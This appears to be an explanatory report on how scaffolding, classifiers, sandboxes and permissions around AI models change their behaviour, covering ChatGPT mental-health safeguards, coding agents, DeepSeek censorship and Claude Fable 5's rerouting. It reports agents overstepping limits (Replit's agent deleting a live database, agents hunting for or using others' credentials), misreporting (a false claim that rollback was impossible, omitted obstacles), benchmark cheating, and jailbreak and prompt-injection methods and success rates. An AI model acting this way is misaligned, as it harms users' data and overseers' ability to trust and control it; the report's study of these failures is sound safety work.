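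Routing changes the answer without changing any weights. If the 52% reduction that clinicians found also held in ordinary use, moving a conversation from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5 would roughly halve the chance of an undesired answer. But routing can only help when the software detects that a conversation is sensitive. OpenAI's October figures don't show how often the software missed a sensitive conversation, or how much of the 65% came from routing.

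A person who chose GPT-4o might also think an answer from the other model came from GPT-4o. This mattered because GPT-4o was still available when the family amended its complaint in October.

### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The family's lawyers called them superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on. The lawyers also cited a *Washington Post* reporter who got around the controls within minutes, and said the controls didn't alert parents when a child discussed suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says parents do receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. It also reports "encouraging engagement from families", but gives no figures for how many families use the controls or whether the notifications have helped anyone.

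Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose parents do nothing. Software estimates whether the user is an adult, and ChatGPT applies stricter limits if the user probably isn't. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI would introduce age-based restrictions more fully in December. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra's limits for teenagers relied partly on these predictions. The published before-and-after figures on sensitive conversations don't measure the effect of age prediction or how often it mistakes a teenager for an adult.

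It might not have been the missing safeguard in Adam's case, because the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had begun adding protections when it knew a user was under 18, but it didn't say whether a note in the memory counted as knowing. If it didn't count, the scaffolding could store a user's age without applying those protections.

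Altman's October 2025 post also showed how quickly a company can loosen protections. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now relax the restrictions in most cases.

### Safety summaries in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training to help the model connect later requests with earlier signs of danger. It also describes safety summaries, short notes about serious risks in a user's earlier conversations. A separate model writes these notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and gives them to the main model only when relevant. A teenager who mentioned a suicide attempt on Monday could then get a more careful answer to an ambiguous question on Thursday.

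In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses rose by 50%. Across separate conversations, they rose by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, but since a rate can't exceed 100%, a 50% rise means that ChatGPT had previously responded safely in at most two-thirds of the long conversations tested. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on another set of difficult long conversations. The tests were different, and the models probably were too, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as a general measure of safety in long conversations.

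The summaries are part of the scaffolding, while the ability to use them well comes from training. OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed to the 39%. It compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference, so the summaries' effect on ordinary chats is clearer than their contribution to safety. In more than 4,000 checks, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An error in a note about suicide could make ChatGPT treat a person wrongly in later conversations.

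### The lawsuits in late 2026

Many more plaintiffs have sued since August 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding. Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but largely identical lawsuits on October 14. Private plaintiffs filed five more that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of them, said one case concerned the death of a 15-year-old.

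The states mainly accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe when they were harmful. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. A court can decide whether the safety claims were misleading by comparing them with how ChatGPT behaved as a whole, without determining which layer failed. The Raines' claim of defective design may require more detail about what OpenAI could have built differently. The company's internal logs could show whether the moderation system produced those scores while Adam was alive.

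KQED reported on December 1, 2026 that families suing OpenAI over deaths were still contesting in a San Francisco court whether the company can be held legally responsible (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

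## Permissions and tool limits in coding agents

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Replit's Agent, consists of a language model and software that runs the model's commands and returns the results so the model can choose its next command. It can therefore do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it.

The damage from a bad command depends on what the command can reach. Deleting every customer record from a test copy wastes a few minutes, but the same command could put the company out of business if it ran on the live database. The scaffolding determines which database the agent can reach.

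Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may try to help by doing more than the user wanted, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last one in practice. A limit on what the agent can reach works in all four cases, because it doesn't depend on why the model produced the command.

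### Four kinds of limit

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user approves its next action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. The protection this gives depends on how carefully the user checks each request.

A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can access. For example, it might limit them to one folder and block the network. The agent could still ruin the files in that folder, but it couldn't send them to anyone or damage the rest of the computer. However, many useful tasks need the network or other parts of the computer, and someone has to configure each exception.

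With separate databases, the agent works on a test copy and has no connection to the live data, so it can wipe the copy without losing real records. But the finished program must eventually run on the live system, and a faulty update can destroy data there.

A limited credential is a password or key that lets the agent take only certain actions. If the key allows reading but not deleting, the database rejects a delete command. This protection fails if the agent can find a stronger key. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model using a colleague's credential after a tool was blocked.

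### Replit's deletion of a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building software with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". A code freeze was also in force, meaning nobody was supposed to change the software.

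The agent deleted the live database anyway. In screenshots Lemkin posted, it called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. These statements are weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote them afterwards in response to Lemkin's questions and could easily have generated a plausible confession whatever the real reason was.

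The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. According to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes as well as code. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

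Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company responded with three changes to the scaffolding. Over the following weekend, it began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

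### A better model or a narrower permission

Lemkin's instructions were text in the conversation, and the software didn't enforce them. The agent could still reach the live database during the freeze, so the data was safe only as long as the model followed the instructions.

Training can evidently make a large difference to whether an agent stays within its limits. In OpenAI's tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its authorized target, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But zero failures in a test doesn't rule out a small failure rate in use, which matters because a busy agent may run thousands of commands. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database.

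Separate databases would have prevented this deletion no matter which model the agent used, because the agent would have had no connection to the live data. The narrower permission is therefore the more dependable remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to work out why the model issued the command.

Separating the agent from the live system would not have corrected the false statement about the rollback. A more accurate model might have avoided it, and so might the same model if the scaffolding had given it reliable information about Replit's recovery tools. Separation also protects less when the user asks the agent to release its finished work, because the agent then needs some way to change the live system. Safety again depends on the model's judgment or on somebody checking the change.

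### How often people approve without looking

A prompt before the deletion would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, but Anthropic's data suggest that many people would have clicked "approve". Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude presents, but they may be rejecting an approach they dislike rather than a danger they see.

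A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work without saying what the study measured. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier that can approve or block actions in place of the user. The published totals give these combinations:

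| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. If both the classifier and a human reviewer had to approve every command, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Human review therefore raises the share of commands blocked by 13.6 percentage points without the classifier and by about half a point with it.

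The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and a developer protecting a real company's data would probably be more careful. But the testers also became less attentive during the sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes alone don't easily explain that decline, and someone who uses an agent all day may see far more than 50 prompts.

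Many people also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as approving everything.

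In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands to decide what to block. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something dangerous. After the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

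Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier did less well on real cases than in the controlled study. In an earlier test, it missed about nine of 52 actions (17%) in which agents had overstepped their instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal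 review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### CaMeL and rules on data flow

A classifier that estimates whether an action is safe will sometimes be wrong. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, which instead uses ordinary software to enforce fixed rules about where data may go. It is designed to stop prompt injection even when the language model is vulnerable to it.

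Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the notes, writes a short program to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs it one step at a time.
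3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, a quarantined model reads them and returns the fact in a fixed format. This model has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the system blocks it or asks the user.

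An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to send every file to an outside address. The quarantined model could be misled by this instruction, but it can't add a step to the program. The attacker might instead replace Bob's address with a different one. The program would then try to send the right document to the wrong person, so separating the two models isn't enough. The labels show that the address came from notes an outsider could edit, and a policy can forbid sending a private document to such an address.

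CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or send data where the policy forbids it, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the policy is right. But on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks that the agent can't plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the steps depend on text that the privileged model isn't allowed to see. Much of programming is similar, since an agent often has to read an error message before deciding what to do next. CaMeL is therefore probably easier to use for an email assistant than for a coding agent.

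CaMeL also does not stop some attacks. Planted text can falsify a document's summary without sending data anywhere forbidden. An attacker may be able to infer private information from, for example, how many times the program requests a web page. Someone also has to write the policies, and if the policies require the user's approval too often, people may start approving requests without reading them. CaMeL's separation of trusted and untrusted text would not have helped Lemkin, because no attacker was involved. A policy against deleting live data would have helped, but so would the same restriction enforced in any other way.

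### Whether a model can learn its limits

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make a broader argument for controls outside the model. They say refusal training suits chatbots because the harm is in the text, which the model can learn to recognize. But the harm in an agent's action, they argue, depends on whether the user authorized it. An action is safe in this respect only when the authority it uses falls within the authority the user granted. They call an action aligned if it also does what the user wanted and isn't under an attacker's control.

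The criticism that existing tests overlook how much authority an agent uses is convincing. Suppose an agent has to delete a file and can do so with either a tool limited to one folder or a tool with access to the whole account. A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied would score both choices the same, even though the second tool has far more authority than the task requires.

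The paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. In one study, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, but it carried out an account deletion 78% of the time when attackers made it sound like a routine software test. In another, models without such training faced no attacker, yet they used only the authority they needed throughout in under 15% of requests. Li and Zhao explain that powerful tools are often easier for a model to use because they require fewer details, such as a folder name.

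Li and Zhao go too far when they conclude from this that training cannot make actions safe because the model never sees what the user authorized. Lemkin had stated his limits in the conversation, and a model can learn to follow such instructions. GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that training can teach restraint. But Li and Zhao are right that the text the model sees is often incomplete. In another example from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

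Controls outside the model need the same missing information. Software can reliably compare an action with a list of permissions, but somebody has to write the list. Li and Zhao call writing this list an open problem for tasks whose steps aren't known in advance.

### Typed action contracts in a business application

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) describe a system they built for a setting where the possible actions are known. The company's application publishes a list of actions, each with a typed contract specifying what information it needs, who may perform it and how to check it. The system shows the model only the actions that the current user is allowed to perform. When the model proposes one, software checks the details. If a name matches several records, the user has to choose one, and sensitive actions can also require confirmation. The application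 then carries out the action through its normal code, and the model never gets direct access to the database.

They ran 25 trials in a working business application, covering seven kinds of failure, and repeated them with some of the safety layers off.

| | All layers on | Some layers off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Changes to the wrong record | 0 | 2 |

The application's own permission checks stopped most of the unsafe actions even with the new layers off, so the new layers prevented fewer than their number might suggest. The two wrong changes passed those checks because the user was allowed to change both records and the requests were correctly formed. A limited credential would not have stopped them either, so the system needed to ask which record the user meant.

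The extra checks also seem to have made the agent more useful. Specific error messages helped the model correct its requests. Without them, it retried blindly or reported success when nothing had happened. With only 25 trials in each condition, the difference of six completed tasks could partly be luck, and Sohail and Haider were testing their own system. Even in so small a study, the two wrong changes show a kind of mistake that permission checks can't catch.

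### The same scaffolding around different models

How much a control contributes depends on the model it surrounds. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each on agents in Claude Code and Codex. Each product has an automated reviewer that can approve actions in place of the user. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model and product | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
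|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Turning on the reviewer lowered the rate by about 13 points for Sol and by less than a tenth of a point for the Claude models. Claude Code's reviewer had almost nothing left to stop, so this difference doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs and left out the protections in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

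Scaffolding can also make a model look more honest. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether agents solved programming tasks themselves or found the published answers. It confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Claude Fable 5.1, 38 by Claude Opus 5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. But Astra ran in Codex, whose sandbox blocked easy ways to cheat, such as reading the project's history or downloading the finished fix. Astra may well be less inclined to cheat, but Endor Labs would have to run all three models in the same sandbox to find out by how much.

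The software around a model can also affect how accurately the model reports on its own work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, according to an overview relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, an agent might finish a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

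A company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software without those instructions may see more omissions than a Codex user does. Even in Codex, a user who needs to know whether a database still exists should check the database itself.

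## Open-weight models: DeepSeek inside and outside its own app

When a company downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers, it runs the model without the developer's system prompt, classifiers and scaffolding, so the model's behavior comes from the weights or from something the company has added. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 both in a free app and as downloadable weights, which let people compare a leading model's behavior inside and outside its developer's app. Users soon found that R1 avoided subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

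### Blocking in the app

Companies in China must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before they launch it to the public. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, describes rules for these services that call for keyword libraries of at least 10,000 entries. A company can apply a keyword list with ordinary software, whatever its model has learned.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) used the data that servers send to users' browsers to find where five services, including DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi, block content. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, when DeepSeek, Kimi or two of the others blocked a question before the model answered, they blocked it in all five attempts. Blocks on answers were far less consistent. Of 349 questions that led to a blocked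 answer, only 29 did so every time. One would expect this if the filters look for particular words, because the question stays the same while the model words its answer differently on each attempt.

Lantern reports that DeepSeek's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as its complete ones. The model had usually written most of an answer before the service withdrew it, so in these cases the refusal came from the app.

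Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, likewise found that companies' web chatbots censored many prompts that the downloaded models answered. The gap was widest for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts, while Alibaba's chat site was much stricter. The paper gives no rates for the chat sites, so the size of the gap is unknown.

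### Censorship in R1's weights

R1 kept much of its censorship when run outside DeepSeek's app. Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on subjects that Chinese censors had deleted from the internet. They dropped any question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety training couldn't explain a refusal. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

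R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these questions it skipped the reasoning, gave a stock statement favorable to China in 97.3% of cases, and openly refused in 2.7%. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of this behavior. That is a good reason to measure accuracy as well, as Pan and Xu did in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* when they put 145 political questions to Chinese and Western models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the questions and the Western ones at most 3%.

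R1's censorship rate on the 10,030 questions is 100% only because the researchers selected questions that R1 censored. They also wrote a new set, with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It didn't censor when they asked it to summarize or translate sensitive articles, so a company that used R1 only for translation might never notice the censorship.

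The same 10,030 questions gave very different results with related models:

| Model | How the researchers ran it | Censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | Their own machines | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1-1776, a retrained R1 | Perplexity's API | 0% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same pretrained model, which suggests that most of R1's censorship came from fine-tuning. But the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models, because the set includes only questions that R1 censored, so it leaves out any that only V3 would have censored.

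DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. They picked up R1's reasoning but hardly any of its censorship. Naseh and colleagues showed that distillation can easily transfer censorship too. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's own examples therefore probably contained very few censored answers.

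R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to that time in tests by SpeechMap, a nonprofit that measures what models will discuss (cited in China Media Project, 2025).

### Retraining R1

Perplexity, an American search company, made R1-1776 by further training R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored subjects. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in its answers.

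They also got R1 to answer, without retraining it, by inserting the opening words of its usual reasoning. R1 then continued reasoning and fully answered 97.86% of the questions. The knowledge was still in the weights, and the censorship depended heavily on how the response began, much like the shallow refusals Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2.

The retrained model, R1-1776, didn't necessarily give more accurate answers. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the questions and had two OpenAI models compare the accuracy of R1-1776's answers with those they had drawn out of the original R1. One judge preferred the original's answer 62.5% of the time and the other 58.2%. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. This is modest evidence, because Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's method with their own and model judges make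 mistakes. But a model that has stopped repeating official statements can still get its facts wrong, and a test that only measures censorship won't detect those errors.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so anyone who retrains a model to remove censorship needs to retest those refusals.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives three main results on safety and censorship:

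- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the companies' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights are private. CAISI must have used a hosted service for those models, so it was comparing DeepSeek's weights alone with American models that may have had other defenses around them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later jailbreak test that covered only models hosted by their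 own developers, notes that such companies usually add these defenses.

The jailbreak result could therefore partly reflect the American models' classifiers. The best check is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI doesn't serve through its own API, so OpenAI's production classifiers can't have protected it. CAISI found that gpt-oss matched or exceeded all the DeepSeek models in resisting planted instructions. Under a well-known jailbreak, the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests, and gpt-oss did not. Some of the gap must therefore come from DeepSeek's training, not just from missing outer layers. Nobody can tell how much of the difference between 94% and 8% is due to training without a version of GPT-5 or Opus 4 that lacks its outer layers.

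CAISI tested DeepSeek without its app's filters, which probably improved its results on political questions. The test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3%. These rates are far below those in *R1dacted*, but CAISI tested a different model and hadn't selected its questions for being censored.

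The announcement was openly political. It quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's later evaluations describe their configurations in more detail.

### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own cloud servers. It accessed the American models through APIs and changed their safeguards depending on the test.

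| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No outer safeguards added | Outer safeguards off |
| Safeguards and security | No outer safeguards added | Outer safeguards on, including classifiers |

CAISI kept the models' trained refusals in place in both tests, so its capability test is much closer to a comparison of weights, while its safeguards test compares weights alone with complete systems. CAISI set up the safeguards test this way to match how people would use each model, with GLM-5.2 running on their own servers and Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in the form offered to the public. It warns that testing through Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own APIs might give different results, especially on safety.

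CAISI used ExploitBench in both tests. In the safeguards test, it gave the models ten of the benchmark's exploit-building tasks. GLM-5.2 never refused, and CAISI concluded that its safeguards allow this kind of help. In the capability test, with outer safeguards off, the American models did the same kind of work and outperformed GLM-5.2, with Opus 4.8 completing 38% of the steps and GPT-5.5 41%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Trained refusals evidently didn't keep the American models from building exploits either. If the public versions of those models stop such work, it is mostly because of their classifiers, which GLM-5.2 didn't have.

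The results for biology are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI published no matching test of the American weights without classifiers. GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models on these questions, and it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and planted instructions. Evidently, not every open-weight model from China has the weaknesses CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models.

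*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used another configuration. The two institutes published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing K3's weights. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. They turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure capability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The safeguard finding applies to K3 as the testers accessed it, so it doesn't show whether a filter in front of the weights failed or there was no filter.

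There is less evidence about political censorship in recent models. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. R1-0528, still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. These figures aren't comparable with those for V3.1 because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published results on capability and cost, but none on censorship or safeguards.

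DeepSeek released V3 and R1 about a month apart, yet the two models behaved very differently on the same questions. R1's rates are therefore a poor guide to how DeepSeek V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro would behave. Moonshot also removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as two open-weight models, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. In the model card, OpenAI warns that once the weights are public, attackers could fine-tune away the refusals, and OpenAI couldn't add protections or withdraw access. Developers who want safeguards like those around OpenAI's own products may have to build them. OpenAI also advises developers to filter the model's written reasoning before showing it to users, because it hadn't trained that reasoning to be free of harmful content. gpt-oss was worse than OpenAI's o4-mini at following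 a system prompt when a user tried to override it, so developers can't rely on instructions alone.

Since OpenAI could not count on any outer layer, it estimated the worst case by itself fine-tuning the model for misuse. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to make the larger model comply with harmful requests. They then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology tasks, with web browsing, and another at hacking challenges, with tools for running code. Neither version reached "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework, and both did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model also below that level. In biology, the fine-tuned model was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

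CAISI's safeguards tests measured how easily someone could misuse a model through prompts alone. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because people can also remove refusals from downloaded weights. OpenAI tested that case by removing gpt-oss's refusals and measuring what the model could then do. But its estimate depends on 2025 training methods and tools. The weights remain available while both improve, so an attacker in 2026 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

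### The same weights on different hosts

A weights-only test is most informative about behavior that a host is unlikely to change. If R1 running on a private machine answers a question about Taiwan with an official statement, a product built on R1 will probably do the same unless its developer has fixed this. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products can inherit such censorship without their users knowing. An ordinary classifier can block a misleading answer but can't supply an accurate one. To get an accurate answer, the host has to retrain the model, prompt it differently or use another model.

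Harmful requests are different, because blocking the answer is often enough. CAISI's 94% figure for R1-0528 is therefore a poor guide to how often a hosted product with good classifiers would give harmful help, though it does indicate how much those classifiers would have to block.

The host's settings can also affect how a model performs. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. It also found that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the model was working properly, but not that it refuses requests as often as it does on Z.ai's servers.

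Even within one company's service, a model's behavior can depend on how requests reach it. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, put 2,967 questions about company reports to 20 models. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions through Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through an intermediary that passed them to the same Moonshot servers. The most likely explanation is a filter on the direct route. Tests of the downloaded weights would probably have missed these refusals, so a company that plans to use Kimi for financial questions should test it through the route its customers will use.

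## Why users, evaluators and buyers credit or blame the wrong layer

Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, after almost three weeks offline, and users soon complained that Anthropic had weakened the model. On BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, its debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, relays the news site Decrypt's explanation that a new classifier had sent nine of the 12 debugging tasks to a different model and the benchmark had scored each of those nine as zero.

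### The new classifier of July 2026

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, when the US government placed export controls on it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. The fault was in the safeguards. Fable 5 showed no unusual ability, since every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

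Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The day before Fable 5 returned, the company warned that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer those requests.

Anthropic's warning supports the explanation that Saxton relays, but the exact figures come from one news report. They also don't quite match a simple average, since three perfect scores and nine zeros would average 25.0, though the benchmark may weight its tasks unequally or give partial credit. Three tasks are too few to show whether the model itself had changed.

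Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives better evidence, because the company ran the same benchmarks on both releases.

| Mercor's test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software: debugging from a running system's records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in debugging, where Anthropic had said the classifier would interfere. Weaker weights would probably have lowered the professional-services score too. The debugging loss was about a third as large as the loss on BridgeBench, perhaps partly because Opus 4.8 could earn points on the tasks it took over.

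Mercor attributes the change to the classifier but also writes that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis". A reader who saw only that sentence would think the model had lost a skill.

### Scoring a product that contains two models

A tester who is measuring Fable 5 and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 has to decide whether to count it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what several testers decided in June. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, published one set of scores that counted these answers and one that did not. It did the same in September in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

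| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks scored as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

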